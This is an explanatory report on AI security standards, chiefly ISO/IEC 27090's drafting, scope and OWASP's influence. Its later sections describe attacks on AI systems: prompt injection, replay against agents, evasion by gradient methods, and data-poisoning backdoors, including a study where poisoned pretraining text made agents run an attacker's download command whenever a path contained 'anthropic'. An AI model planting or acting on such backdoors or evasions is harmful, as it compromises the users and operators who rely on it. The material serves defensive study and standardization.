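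The certificates still have value because they show that an outside auditor found a working process for identifying risks, that named people are answerable for those risks, and that management has to review the results. A company that already reviews its risks regularly can also add a new attack to that review when it learns of one. BSI's *ISO/IEC 27001 certified?* makes a fairly modest case for ISO/IEC 27001, saying that certification demonstrates "a clear commitment to information security" and shows that the organization identifies and manages risk. It treats the governance of AI as an open question for a company that holds only this certificate. BSI sells certification to both standards, so it has an interest in raising the question, but it is right that ISO/IEC 27001 leaves it open.

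ai-era.pages.dev objects that the 38 controls of ISO/IEC 42001 contain nothing testable, so outsiders cannot verify whether a certified company has working defences against prompt injection. That is true of the list in Annex A. A certified company may nevertheless have such defences, because it can add controls of its own, and an auditor will then check that they exist. The difficulty for a customer is that a company with these extra controls and a company without them receive the same certificate.

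A customer's most useful step is therefore to ask for both Statements of Applicability and check whether they name the attacks. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to make the controls it needs available to interested parties "as appropriate", which leaves it considerable room to refuse. ISO/IEC 27001 doesn't require a company to show its statement to customers. Even a complete statement describes only what the company does about an attack, and somebody has to test the AI system to find out whether it withstands that attack.

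### Certificates and editions in late 2026

ISO/IEC 27001 is by far the more common of the two. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) reports 96,709 valid certificates for it, covering 179,877 sites. The growth rate is hard to judge because ISO changed its method for that edition. Bright Defense's *ISO 27001* (2026) explains that ISO used to rely on certification bodies to submit their numbers voluntarily and now takes them from a central database.

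Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025*, published in autumn 2026, includes ISO/IEC 42001 for the first time. It reports more than 3.28 million valid certificates across all the standards it covers, as of 31 December 2025, counting only those from accredited certification bodies. For ISO/IEC 42001 alone, ai-era.pages.dev gives a rough figure of more than 100 certified organizations in the first 18 months, including AWS, the AI developer Anthropic and the accounting firm KPMG.

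Neither standard has gained any controls against attacks on AI since its publication. According to Bright Defense, there was no new edition of ISO/IEC 27001 as of August 2026, and companies had to follow the 2022 text together with a 2024 amendment. The amendment requires organizations to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue for them, a requirement that ISO/IEC 42001 had contained from the start. Certificates for the previous edition, from 2013, became invalid at the end of October 2025.

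ISO/IEC 42001 is also still in its first edition. On 13 March 2026 the European standards organization CEN approved the ISO/IEC text as a European standard without modification. National standards bodies in 34 countries, including Germany, France and the United Kingdom, had until September to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

The biggest change was to ISO/IEC 27000. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27000:2026* describes the 2026 edition as "no longer a terminology document". It is now an overview of the family of information security standards and defines only the terms it uses. This affects ISO/IEC 27001, which has no definitions of its own and refers readers to ISO/IEC 27000 without naming an edition. Under ISO/IEC 27001's own rules, that means the latest edition, so any term that SC 27 dropped from the 2026 edition no longer has a formal definition in ISO/IEC 27001. ISO/IEC 42001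 avoids this problem for "information security" because SC 42 copied the 2018 definition into the text. Auditors will probably keep using the old definitions of the other dropped terms.

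## 2022 to 2026: how ISO/IEC 27090 was drafted, voted on and published

Unlike ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 27090 names specific attacks, but it was only a draft until October 2026. SC 27 took the draft through every stage of the ISO/IEC procedure. Meanwhile, the volunteers behind the OWASP AI Exchange offered a lot of text for it, and at least one published claim overstates how much of that text was included.

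### Dates and votes

| Date | Step | What it decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | SC 27 starts project 27090 | AI security will get a full international standard |
| 21 March 2024 | Voting and comments on the committee draft close | The text can go to all national bodies once the experts have dealt with the comments |
| 16 April to 10 July 2025 | Public comment and vote on the draft international standard | The text passes, but probably with technical changes to make |
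| 12 March 2026 | ISO registers the final draft | The revised text is ready for the last vote |
| 18 August 2026 | Vote on the final draft ends | The countries approve the text as it stands |
| 14 October 2026 | Publication | Organizations can buy and apply the standard |

Working group 4 began developing the standard in 2022, according to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a reference page by the consultancy IsecT. Unlike preliminary work item 7699, the full project had a deadline.

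ISO/IEC closed the vote on the committee draft on 21 March 2024. Members get 8 to 16 weeks for this step, so the draft must have gone out between the end of November 2023 and late January 2024. SC 27 held a plenary meeting in April but passed no resolutions on any of working group 4's projects because the group had not met beforehand (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27, 2024).

The October 2024 resolutions of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 name Milan Patel of the United Kingdom as the editor of ISO/IEC 27090, the person who maintains the draft and works the experts' comments into it. Of the eight full projects listed for working group 4, ISO/IEC 27090 was the only one without a co-editor. The group also changed convenors. Faud Khan of Canada took over from Johann Amsenga, who had run the group for more than twelve years. Khan
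 started as acting convenor at very short notice, with a regular term from January 2025.

The same resolutions set target dates of 15 December 2024 for the draft international standard of ISO/IEC 27090 and 2 May 2025 for publication. This schedule was optimistic because the vote takes 12 weeks and publication up to six, which left less than two weeks for everything else. It could have worked only if the countries had asked for no technical changes. At the same meeting, SC 27 gave the privacy companion, ISO/IEC 27091, nine more months but did not extend the schedule for ISO/IEC 27090.

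Voting on the draft of ISO/IEC 27090 started in April 2025, although a list of upcoming ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 ballots had scheduled it to start before the March plenary. BSI's *Draft ISO/IEC 27090* (2025) dates the British edition to 16 April. DIN took public comments on the ISO/IEC (2025) draft until 9 July, and ISO/IEC closed the vote on 10 July. The standard came out more than 17 months after its target date.

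Neither ISO's lists nor the national catalogues give a tally for the 2025 vote or the final vote in 2026. Both drafts must have met the double threshold, but a fairly close vote would have been enough, so publication doesn't prove that the text was uncontroversial.

The standard went through a final draft, which suggests that SC 27 made technical changes after the 2025 vote, because an unchanged text could have gone straight to publication. The experts spent eight months on the revision, and ISO/IEC registered the final draft on 12 March 2026. According to the July issue of ISO's monthly list (2026), the national bodies received it in June and had until 18 August to vote. ISO/IEC (2026) published the standard eight weeks after that deadline.

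### From "failures" to "compromises"

The title changed several times during drafting, and the scope changed too, though not always at the same time. Item 7699 and the scope of the committee draft both covered "security threats and failures". In the April 2025 draft, the title was just "security threats", but the scope still covered "threats and failures" (ISO/IEC, 2025). After the vote that summer, the title became "security threats and compromises", and the scope changed to match.

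SC 27 often records a reason for changing a project's title or scope, as it did in October 2024 for the titles of three privacy projects. Its resolutions from that meeting contain no such change for ISO/IEC 27090, so readers have to infer the reasons from the wording.

The word "failures" in the old title was ambiguous. A spam filter fails when a spammer disguises a message, but it also fails when people start writing their emails differently and the filter can't adapt. Readers could have expected advice on both. But the entry for item 7699 was already about failures that attackers cause, so the working group probably never intended to cover the second kind. "Compromises" describes the intended scope better, since a system is compromised when somebody has successfully attacked it.

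The change to the scope went further. Under the old scope, the standard would help organizations understand the consequences of security threats "to AI systems", which could include a stolen password for the mail server. The new scope limits this to threats "specific to" AI systems. For the spam filter, that still includes the thousands of fake accounts that mark spam as wanted, but not the theft of the server. Many other SC 27 standards cover ordinary threats like theft, and repeating them would have made this one longer without making it more useful.

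The countries commented on a version with a broader scope in 2025. They received the narrower version later, and in 2026 they could only accept or reject it.

A smaller change, to the title, could mislead buyers. The final draft's title still began with "Guidance for" when ISO registered the draft in March 2026, but these words were gone from the ISO/IEC (2026) edition that DIN listed in June. The word "guidance" was also removed from the scope. The standard still sets no requirements, and ISO still calls its contents guidance in its summary, but the title no longer shows this. In June 2026, the German title on DIN's page reflected none of these changes and still described a guide ("Leitfaden") to threats and failures ("Fehlern").

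### What ChatGPT changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, months after the entry for item 7699. No version of the standard's scope from 2024 to 2026 mentions generative AI or language models, and each covers AI systems in general.

According to ISO27001security, the published standard's list of attacks includes prompt injection, which is possible only against systems that follow instructions in text. Item 7699 explains AI failures in terms of development and data, which fits poisoning well but not prompt injection through a stranger's email to an assistant. The working group may have already thought of prompt injection in 2022, but it seems more likely that they added it after ChatGPT had made it a common problem.

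Material available to the experts during the committee draft vote did include prompt injection. *(Gen)AI security & privacy controls* (Van der Veer, 2024), a slide deck dated 19 February 2024, listed both direct prompt injection, where the user types the hostile text, and indirect prompt injection, where the text reaches the model through something like an email. The deck presents the threats in the OWASP AI Exchange, so it doesn't show what was in SC 27's draft that month.

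ChatGPT also led to new ways of misusing AI, which the working group left out of the standard. The standard has guidance for mail providers on emails that hijack their AI assistants, but none on spammers who use a chatbot to write thousands of convincing messages. *AI security standard 27090*, a blog post that ISO27001security published at the final draft stage, called the focus on deliberate attacks against AI systems too narrow for a project that began in the year of ChatGPT. The site wasn't sure how that focus had come about.

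The draft left out crime committed with the help of AI partly because SC 27 had approved a project about threats to AI systems. Such crime is a separate subject with different victims and defences, and adding it in 2023 would have meant rewriting the scope and much of the draft. The site has a stronger point about accidents and design flaws, because they also harm the owner of an AI system and a standard about "failures" could have covered them.

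### The OWASP AI Exchange

Anybody can propose changes to the Exchange, OWASP's free guide to AI security. Rob van der Veer, who has worked in AI since 1992, founded and leads the project. He is also chief AI officer of Software Improvement Group, a Dutch company that sells a software analysis platform and advice. According to CIO Influence's *Advancing AI Security Together The Mission of OWASP AI Exchange*, the guide benefited from that company's threat model. In May 2024 van der Veer counted 35 experts in the project. OWASP now credits 83 people from 25 countries, and the guide has grown to 383 pages.

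OWASP intended the AI Exchange to support ISO/IEC 27090, among other uses, from the beginning. It said at the launch that the Exchange would benefit the standard, and the project's roadmap includes a step for feeding the finished text into it. OWASP's *AI Exchange Charter* states the aim as "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards". The volunteers gave up their copyright, so a committee can copy any passage without asking permission or naming the source.

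Van der Veer explained the thinking in an ITSPmagazine podcast, *Leaning in on ISO 5338, ISO 27090/27091, and the OWASP AI Exchange*. He said that AI security changes quickly and needs experts from many fields, and that no single committee can have all of them. He was talking mainly about CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organizations, but the argument also applies to SC 27. Its experts know a great deal about passwords, networks and audits, but in 2022 far fewer people anywhere knew how to poison a training set.

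### How the material reached SC 27

The February 2024 slides call "ISO 27090" one of the Exchange's active liaisons, but OWASP's formal liaison status was with CEN and CENELEC. Van der Veer (2024) reported that status to OWASP's board in May, in *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary*. OWASP had applied in January, and the European countries had approved the request after a six-week vote. For about 700 dollars a year per working group, OWASP could read that group's documents, contribute text and attend meetings.

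The group that mattered most to him was a joint CEN and CENELEC group, which was writing security requirements for the EU's AI Act and liaising with ISO on ISO/IEC 27090. The European draft built on the same material from the Exchange. OWASP thus had a formal but indirect route to SC 27's project. SC 27 itself approved only one new outside liaison in October 2024, the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership.

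Van der Veer could also bring the Exchange's ideas to ISO/IEC 27090 more directly, as a member of its working group. He told the board that OWASP's involvement in both the European work and ISO/IEC 27090 had until then "depended completely" on him. The vote on the committee draft had closed in March, two months before he sent this message, so any of the Exchange's ideas in that draft probably came through him or the European group, not through OWASP as a recognized organization.

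The new status was partly a matter of respect. Some people in the European committees had asked what OWASP was, and its role "wasn't always taken seriously" because it is not an official standards body. Van der Veer expected them to start treating the text as input from a liaison rather than as something he and his team had prepared. He also hoped that other OWASP members could stand in for him. In July the board decided to set up a project to coordinate its links with standards organizations. He asked not to be part of it, because he needed his time for the Exchange, the European group and ISO/IEC 27090.

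### Seventy pages offered, 46 pages printed

In February 2025, two months before the draft international standard, van der Veer wrote to OWASP's board that OWASP had contributed the AI Exchange's security framework to ISO/IEC 27090 and to the European standard (*OWASP's role in standardization*, 2025). He proposed a press release saying that OWASP "leads the way in pragmatic AI standards and guidelines". OWASP now says on the *AI Exchange* website that the guide "shaped" ISO/IEC 27090.

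The people who made these statements had a reason to, since van der Veer openly wanted recognition for OWASP. But the statements are vague enough to be true, because a contribution can shape a standard even if the committee adopts only its list of attacks and writes its own text about each.

Akto, a security vendor, went much further, claiming on its blog that ISO/IEC 27090 and ISO/IEC 27091 each include 70 pages of content from the Exchange. The whole draft of ISO/IEC 27090 was shorter than that. DIN's shop lists the ISO/IEC (2025) draft at 46 pages, and BSI's edition of the same text has 56.

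The number may still have a real basis. The Exchange could well have offered SC 27 some 70 pages, from which the experts took what they needed, shortened it and rewrote it in ISO's required style. Akto, or an earlier source, would then have confused what OWASP offered with what SC 27 accepted. This is consistent with Van der Veer's own slides, in which he says that the European committee adopted the Exchange's content "verbatim" but makes no such claim for ISO.

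Comparing the contents gives only weak evidence. ISO27001security lists poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model inversion, model stealing, prompt injection and output injection among the attacks in the published standard. In output injection, a model's answer contains text or code that attacks the system that receives it. All seven were on van der Veer's slides in February 2024. But SC 42 had described poisoning, evasion and model stealing in 2020, before the Exchange existed, and researchers had written about membership inference and model inversion for years, so any competent group would have listed most of the seven. Output injection is slightly stronger evidence because it is a less obvious choice, although web security experts have long known about similar attacks.

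The final scope also resembles the Exchange's charter, under which contributors are to focus on topics specific to AI and on threats to AI systems. SC 27 moved the scope closer to the charter when it replaced "failures" and added "specific to". SC 27 had good reasons of its own to make these changes, since its other standards already cover ordinary threats, so the resemblance doesn't prove that OWASP caused them.

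The Exchange very likely had a substantial influence on which attacks SC 27 covered and how it grouped them. It is unclear how much of the Exchange's wording survived, and this is harder to find out because the copyright waiver allowed SC 27 to use passages without marking them.

### Expertise and influence

The arrangement benefited SC 27, which got the work of dozens of specialists without having to recruit them, in a field where its own expertise was limited. Otherwise, the standard would have been written by people who knew a lot about information security but knew about attacks on AI mainly from reading. The Exchange is also open to everyone, including people who would never pay for a standard or join a national committee. A researcher who finds an error in its advice on poisoning can report it on GitHub the same day.

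The risk is that so few people connect all these documents. OWASP's *Connect with us* describes van der Veer as founder of the Exchange, a working group member for ISO/IEC 27090 and ISO/IEC 27091, and a co-editor of the European work for the AI Act. His employer sells advice on the same subject. None of this is improper, and many standards depend on a few people willing to write unpaid. But a reader who finds the same classification of attacks in the Exchange, the ISO/IEC standard and the European draft may take it for three independent opinions, although it is to some extent the same opinion repeated.

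The procedure offers some protection against van der Veer putting in something that suited only his employer. Patel, not van der Veer, edited the text. Only national bodies vote, and all of them could vote on the last two drafts, so many people had the chance to object.

These checks are better at catching errors than omissions. A national expert can spot a mistake in a page on evasion, but can notice that an attack is missing only if they already know about it. People with that knowledge were scarce, which was the reason for turning to the Exchange. A second editor with a different background, such as a researcher who attacks models professionally, would have been an easy additional safeguard.

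## October 2026: the scope, structure and limits of the published standard

The official scope of ISO/IEC 27090:2026 is three sentences long and is public in the catalogues of national standards bodies. The standard is for organizations of every type and size "that develop or use AI systems", including companies, government bodies and charities. Its stated aim is to help them understand the consequences of AI-specific security threats throughout a system's life, and how to detect and mitigate these threats.

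The words "or use" extend the scope to many organizations that have never trained a model. A law firm that rents mailboxes from the mail provider uses the provider's spam filter but can't inspect its training data or change its weights. The firm can use the advice on poisoning mainly to decide what to ask the provider.

### Clauses 5 to 7

Most of what is public about the contents comes from Gary Hinson, the consultant who writes ISO27001security. According to his outline, the standard has three main clauses:

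- Clause 5: Application of information security
- Clause 6: Types of potential compromise to AI systems
- Clause 7: Mitigations and their interactions with threats and other applied mitigations

Clause 5 of the final draft opened with the statement that attacks "can occur throughout the AI system life cycle", ISO27001security reported in June. According to ISO's summary, established cybersecurity practices remain essential. A mail provider with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate should already have most of these practices in place.

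The title of clause 7 suggests that it covers more than a list of measures, which makes sense because measures against different attacks can interfere with each other. For example, the mail provider might record every message that passes through the filter to spot somebody sending test messages to copy the model, but this creates a new store of private mail that an intruder could steal. If the provider deletes old messages to protect its customers' privacy, it may lose the evidence of a slow attack, so it has to choose the two measures together.

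The level of detail in clause 7 is less clear. *Agentic AI Security Gaps in ISO/IEC 27090* (Cowper, 2026), a brief on the final draft, reports that the clause mentions audit logging without specifying the logs' format, when a system should write them or how to protect them from tampering. That would be normal for a guidance standard that applies to organizations of every size, but it leaves the provider's engineers with a lot to decide.

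The headings also use three words for related things, with "compromise" in clause 6, "threats" in clause 7 and "attacks" in the annexes. For the spam filter, the threat is a spammer who might disguise a message, the attack is the disguised message, and the compromise is the filter letting it through. In 2025 ISO27001security complained that the drafts did not keep such terms apart, and asked whether "threats" meant attacks, risks, attackers or incidents. Hinson's page on the published edition does not repeat the complaint, but it still puts "threats" in quotation marks and explains that the word means types of deliberate attack.

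### A page for each attack

The standard covers at least a dozen attacks and gives each about a page, according to ISO27001security. An entry describes the attack, discusses its consequences and explains how to detect and mitigate it. A mail provider might use the entry on poisoning as follows:

- Description. The provider reads how attackers tamper with training data and recognizes its own weak point, which is that it learns from the markings of accounts it has never verified.
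- Consequences. It works out what a poisoned filter would cost. Fraudulent messages would reach customers, and the provider would have to go back to an older version of the filter.
- Detection. It compares the new weights with last week's after each retraining. A fall from 3 to 0 for "prize" would stand out, but a patient spammer could lower the weight by 0.1 a week and get there in 30 weeks, so the provider also compares them with last year's.
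- Mitigation. It gives new accounts less influence on the training.

At about a page each, a dozen such entries would fill about a quarter of the 2025 draft's 46 pages. A page is enough space to tell the provider to monitor its model's weights, but hardly enough to help it decide how large a change should trigger an alert. Readers have to follow the references for that. IsecT's *AI security standard at FDIS* (2026) counted more than 100 references, including standards, academic studies and other guidance.

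To cover the consequences of attacks at different points in a system's life in the standard, SC 27 used the vocabulary in ISO/IEC 22989 and the life-cycle processes in ISO/IEC 5338, which run from the first idea for an AI system to its retirement. For detection and mitigation, it used ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 38507, which advises boards of directors on governing the use of AI. These last two help an organization decide who is responsible for dealing with an attack. They are much less useful for recognizing a poisoned model, so the technical advice must come largely from the research in the bibliography and from the experts.

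Hinson thinks the emphasis on detection may suggest that measures work only against attacks that somebody has noticed. Some measures also work against unnoticed attacks. For example, if the provider limits how far harmless words can lower a message's score, the limit applies to every disguised message. The entries also cover mitigation, so Hinson is objecting only to the emphasis.

### The three annexes

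Annex A maps attacks to the stages of the life cycle and to the assets they harm. In slides from 2024, van der Veer sorted the attacks in the OWASP AI Exchange in a similar way, which gives an idea of what such a map looks like:

| Attack | When it happens | What it harms |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning of training data | Development | Behaviour of the model |
| Leak of training data | Development | Confidentiality of training data |
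| Evasion, prompt injection | Use | Behaviour of the model |
| Model theft | Use | Intellectual property |
| Model inversion, membership inference | Use | Confidentiality of training data |
| Denial of model service | Use | Availability |

With a map like this, the employee responsible for the training messages can look up every threat to them, and the team that runs the live filter can look up what might happen during operation. But a simple map can mislead. The spammer poisons the filter's training by using the live service, so a provider that looked for poisoning only on its developers' computers would miss the fake accounts.

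Annex B covers AI-specific versions of conventional attacks, probably including denial of service. A conventional denial-of-service attack floods a server with requests until it can't respond to other users. A language model needs far more computing power for some requests than for others, so an attacker may be able to overload it with a few very demanding ones. Limiting the number of requests per customer would not stop this.

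Annex C is about federated machine learning, in which several organizations train a model together without showing each other their data. Suppose ten mail providers build a shared spam filter. Each trains on its own customers' mail and sends only the resulting weights to a coordinator, who averages them. If nine providers report a weight of 3 for "prize", a dishonest tenth can bring the average down to 0 by reporting −27. The coordinator can reject such an extreme number but can't check the messages behind a more moderate one, because the providers chose this method to keep their messages private.

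### What the standard leaves out

Hinson's page, last updated on 31 October 2026, appears to be the only detailed review since publication. IsecT, his consultancy, had announced the standard on 19 October with little more than a quotation of its objective. His main criticism is that the standard deals almost entirely with deliberate outside attacks that harm an AI system's owner. He says it "largely" disregards accidents and insiders, so it may mention them somewhere. This is one reader's view, and according to IsecT he also thinks that the draft of the privacy companion, ISO/IEC 27091, "feels rather academic and constrained".

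He counts design flaws, software bugs and power failures as accidents. There is a practical case for leaving them out. A bug doesn't react to defences, but a spammer whose disguise stops working will try another, so accidents and attacks need different tests. Other standards also cover much of the subject. SC 42 writes about robustness and quality, and ISO/IEC 27002 has a control for electricity and other utilities.

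However, operators of an AI system often don't know at first whether anybody is attacking it. If the filter's weight for "prize" drops to 0 overnight, the cause could be fake accounts or a bug in the program that reads users' markings. In either case, the provider's staff would start with the logs and restore an older version of the filter. Advice on telling an attack from an accident would have helped them, and would have suited a standard that emphasizes detection so heavily.

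Leaving out insiders is harder to justify, because an employee who poisons the training data on purpose is an attacker within the official scope. SC 27 could reply that poisoning does the same damage whoever is behind it, and that background checks and separation of duties are part of ordinary information security. This is a good answer for an employee in the accounts department, who would first have to get past the access controls. The answer is weaker, and Hinson's criticism most convincing, when the insider is the engineer who trains the filter. The engineer already has access, changes the weights as part of the job, and knows which changes would raise an alarm.

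ISO/IEC 27090 also leaves out the misuse of AI against third parties, which has different victims and calls for different defences. But its audience includes chatbot developers, who may be the only ones able to notice that a customer is using a chatbot to write thousands of fraudulent emails.

In his June post on ISO27001security, Hinson said that the final draft underrepresented harm to anyone other than the system's owner, including humanity as a whole. He pointed to an MIT study in which more than 200 experts assessed severe risks from AI. The impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 covers such harm, but organizations that use only ISO/IEC 27090 could easily overlook it.

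Hinson also says that the scope excludes "robot wars", in which one AI system attacks another. The official wording contains no such exclusion, so he probably means that the standard has no separate advice on the subject. Separate advice is often unnecessary, because the spam filter receives the same disguised message whether a person or a program wrote it. But a program can make far more attempts. If one disguise in a hundred works, a spammer who writes ten a day needs about ten days to find it, while a program that sends a thousand an hour needs about six minutes. Reviewing the filter once a week might therefore be enough only against a spammer who works by hand.

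The standard also omits the use of AI for defence, and Hinson finds it "quite pessimistic" as a result. This omission is easy to justify because the standard is about protecting AI systems. A provider may well want AI to search millions of markings for fake accounts, but guidance on that would be advice on choosing security tools. Hinson concedes that it is extremely difficult to standardize anything in a field that changes this fast.

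### Agents that use tools

ISO/IEC 27090 covers AI systems in general, so its scope includes agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps with tools such as a mailbox, a web browser or a payment service. Its entry on prompt injection must be relevant to an agent that can forward emails. But no public source shows whether the standard gives specific advice on agents, and neither ISO's summary nor Hinson's outline mentions agents or tools.

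Cowper says that the final draft left agents out. In his reading, it treats prompt injection as an attack on a single request, while an agent can also go wrong over a sequence of actions. For example, a mail assistant might read an invoice, get the user's approval and then send the money. An attacker who copies the approval and submits it again might trigger a second payment. Cowper found nothing in the draft about such replay attacks. He also found no advice on signing a record of each decision before the agent acts, linking the records so that nobody can alter one unnoticed, or permanently closing a finished sequence.

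His company sells a product with a feature for each of these four gaps, so he had a reason to look for them and describe them this way. Replay is also an old attack on ordinary software, so SC 27 could have left replay out of a standard on AI-specific threats and still have included advice on agents elsewhere in the text.

Other standards work suggests that much remains to be done on agents. ITU's *Security framework and requirements for invocation by AI agent* is a project on agents calling tools and other agents. ITU plans to finish it in early 2028 and lists SC 27 among the committees it liaises with. ITU's *LS on the SG17 Agentic AI security and trust standardization programme* (2026), a notice approved on 30 July, informed SC 27 and SC 42 of a wider programme on the subject. This work doesn't show that Cowper is right, because ITU would have good reason to do it even if ISO/IEC 27090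 had a page or two on agents. A company that wants the standard mainly for its agents should check what the entry on prompt injection says about tools before relying on the text.

### What it costs to read the standard

DIN offers the final draft by ISO/IEC from 233.60 euros, while the 2025 draft started at 76.70 euros. Each national body sets its own price for the published text, which in the United Kingdom is BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026). A few hundred euros is little for a bank compared with the cost of a certification audit. It is more of an obstacle for a small charity, although the standard's official audience includes charities of every size.

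Much of the related guidance is free. OWASP's AI Exchange is more than eight times as long as the 2025 draft. Hub France IA's *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026), a 137-page white paper from a French AI association, has separate sections on agents and federated learning. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* is also free and links directly to ETSI reports that anyone can download.

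ETSI also publishes its standards for free, including EN 304 223, which came out nine months before ISO/IEC 27090. EN 304 223 contains 13 principles for the phases of an AI system's life cycle and covers indirect prompt injection, according to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*. IDM calls it the first globally applicable cybersecurity standard for AI. ISO/IEC 27090 can still be the first international standard devoted to attacks on AI, because EN 304 223 is a European standard that sets baseline requirements.

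Buyers of ISO/IEC 27090 get a fixed text that countries have voted on, as well as the advice in it. A law firm can name the 2026 edition in its contract with the mail provider, and both sides will know which text they have agreed on. That is harder with the AI Exchange, which volunteers change all the time. The price also limits who checks the advice, because a researcher who might spot a mistake in the entry on poisoning has to buy the standard first.

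## The attacks and mitigations the standard covers

Researchers have published experiments on many of the attacks in ISO/IEC 27090. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends mitigations for all seven attacks that ISO27001security names, though its recommendations may differ from the standard's in places.

Van der Veer's 2024 slides on the Exchange usefully divide the threats into three groups. Most poisoning is a development-time threat. Evasion, membership inference, model inversion and prompt injection are threats through use, and output injection is a runtime threat to the software around the model. Model stealing occurs in all three groups and needs different defences in each, because a thief can copy the files from a developer's computer, copy them from the live server, or rebuild the model from its answers.

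### Data and model poisoning

To poison training data, an attacker needs a way to add material to it. A few thousand email accounts are enough to do this to the spam filter, and an attacker may be able to do it to a large language model by publishing web pages, because developers collect much of the training text for these models from the public web. In model poisoning, the attacker either changes the model's weights directly, which requires access to the files, or offers a tampered model for others to download.

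The most dangerous result is a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. Suppose a spammer invents the word "zxqv", sends harmless messages containing it to his own accounts and marks them as wanted. After retraining, the word has a weight of −10. Nobody else uses it, so the filter works as well as before and passes every test. The spammer can then add "zxqv" to any spam message that scores up to 13, and the filter will deliver it.

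The provider could find this backdoor by listing the filter's most extreme weights, but a neural network has no weight that corresponds to a single word.

Researchers used to measure poisoned text as a share of the training data, typically 0.1%. For a large model, that would be an impractical amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the share matters at all. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained the beginning of an ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish.

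Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when their training text included 250 poisoned documents, but none did with 100. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which did not protect them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

An attacker could easily publish 250 web pages, although some might never reach the training set. The backdoor in this experiment only made models produce gibberish, which is more of a nuisance than a security breach. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether it would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. A different backdoor, which made models switch from English to German, slowly weakened when they kept training the models on clean text.

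A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues tried a more harmful backdoor and did include the further training (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026). They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (pieces of words) of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on its user's computer.

The most effective poison was ordinary prose, such as a programmer's note that a certain folder requires a certain command. The command downloads and runs a script that the attacker hosts and can rewrite at any time. The trigger was any folder path containing "anthropic". Such paths could easily occur on Anthropic's own computers, so the attacker would not have to plant anything there.

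Hu and colleagues gave each agent about 1,000 requests that mentioned such a folder and ran each request 32 times. The largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once on 92.7% of the requests. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts. When the trigger was instead a row of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it, the largest agent issued the command at least once on only 10.5% of requests.

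Counting a request as a success if any of 32 attempts works is reasonable because a widely used agent would meet the trigger many times, though it makes the attack look stronger than a single attempt would. The amount of poisoned data is a more serious objection. A 0.1% share came to about 100 million tokens, compared with roughly 420,000 in the 250 documents of the earlier study. But some attacks still succeeded when Hu and colleagues cut the share to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens.

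Attack success also rose with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% for the next and 92.7% for the largest. All three are small by current standards, so the danger may be greater for the agents people use.

Ordinary quality tests don't reveal such a backdoor. On general benchmarks, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. A developer therefore has to rely on other measures:

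- Checking where data comes from. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can change a page after somebody has approved it. A developer can store a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content, and reject any page whose hash has changed. This is cheap, but it does nothing about pages that were poisoned from the start.
- Filtering the training data for anomalies. Filters can catch crude poison, at the cost of some good data. The programmer's notes in the 2026 experiment look much like real ones and have no fixed format to search for.
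- Signing the model. A digital signature shows that nobody has altered the weights since a developer approved them. OWASP AI Exchange points out that the signature also has to cover the supporting files, such as configurations, because tampering with those can change how the model behaves. But if a developer unknowingly trains a model on poisoned text and then signs it, the signature will be valid.
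- Limiting what the model can do. If an agent's computer can connect only to a short list of approved servers, the attacker's command fails. The agent also becomes less useful for tasks that need the open web.

### Evasion

For evasion, the attacker only has to send the model an input and needs no access to the training process, although knowing the weights helps a great deal.

A model's loss measures how wrong its answer is. Training reduces the loss by changing the model's weights. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to increase the loss. If x is the input, y the right answer and θ the weights, the attacker looks for the change δ that makes the loss L(θ, x + δ, y) as large as possible, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The limit ε keeps the change small, so that a picture still looks the same to a person or a spam message still advertises the same offer.

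To apply this to the spam filter, its score s has to become a probability. A common formula is p = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − s)), which gives 50% at the threshold of 3. The loss on a spam message is −ln p, which is close to 0 when the filter is confident that the message is spam. The spammer starts with the message about a prize and a bank transfer, and allows himself to add at most two harmless words:

| Words added | Score | Probability of spam | Loss | Result |
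|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 88% | 0.13 | Junk |
| "minutes" | 4 | 73% | 0.31 | Junk |
| "meeting" | 3 | 50% | 0.69 | Inbox |
| "meeting" and "minutes" | 2 | 27% | 1.31 | Inbox |

With a limit of two words, adding both gives the largest loss. With a limit of one, "meeting" is the better choice, and it is just enough to keep the message out of junk, because the filter junks only messages that score above 3.

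An attacker can compute a neural network's gradient, which shows how the loss responds to a slight increase in each number of the input, even though the best change can't be read directly from the weights. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues published a simple method that uses the gradient, called the fast gradient sign method: δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL). It changes every pixel of an image by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. These small changes add up to a large one. For example, if an image has 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, changing every pixel this way by 0.05 moves the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5.

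OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* describes two options for an attacker who doesn't know a model's weights. The attacker can send the model thousands of variations of an input and watch how its answers change. Or they can use a transfer attack, in which they find an altered input that fools a similar model and then use it on the target. A transfer attack requires no test queries on the target.

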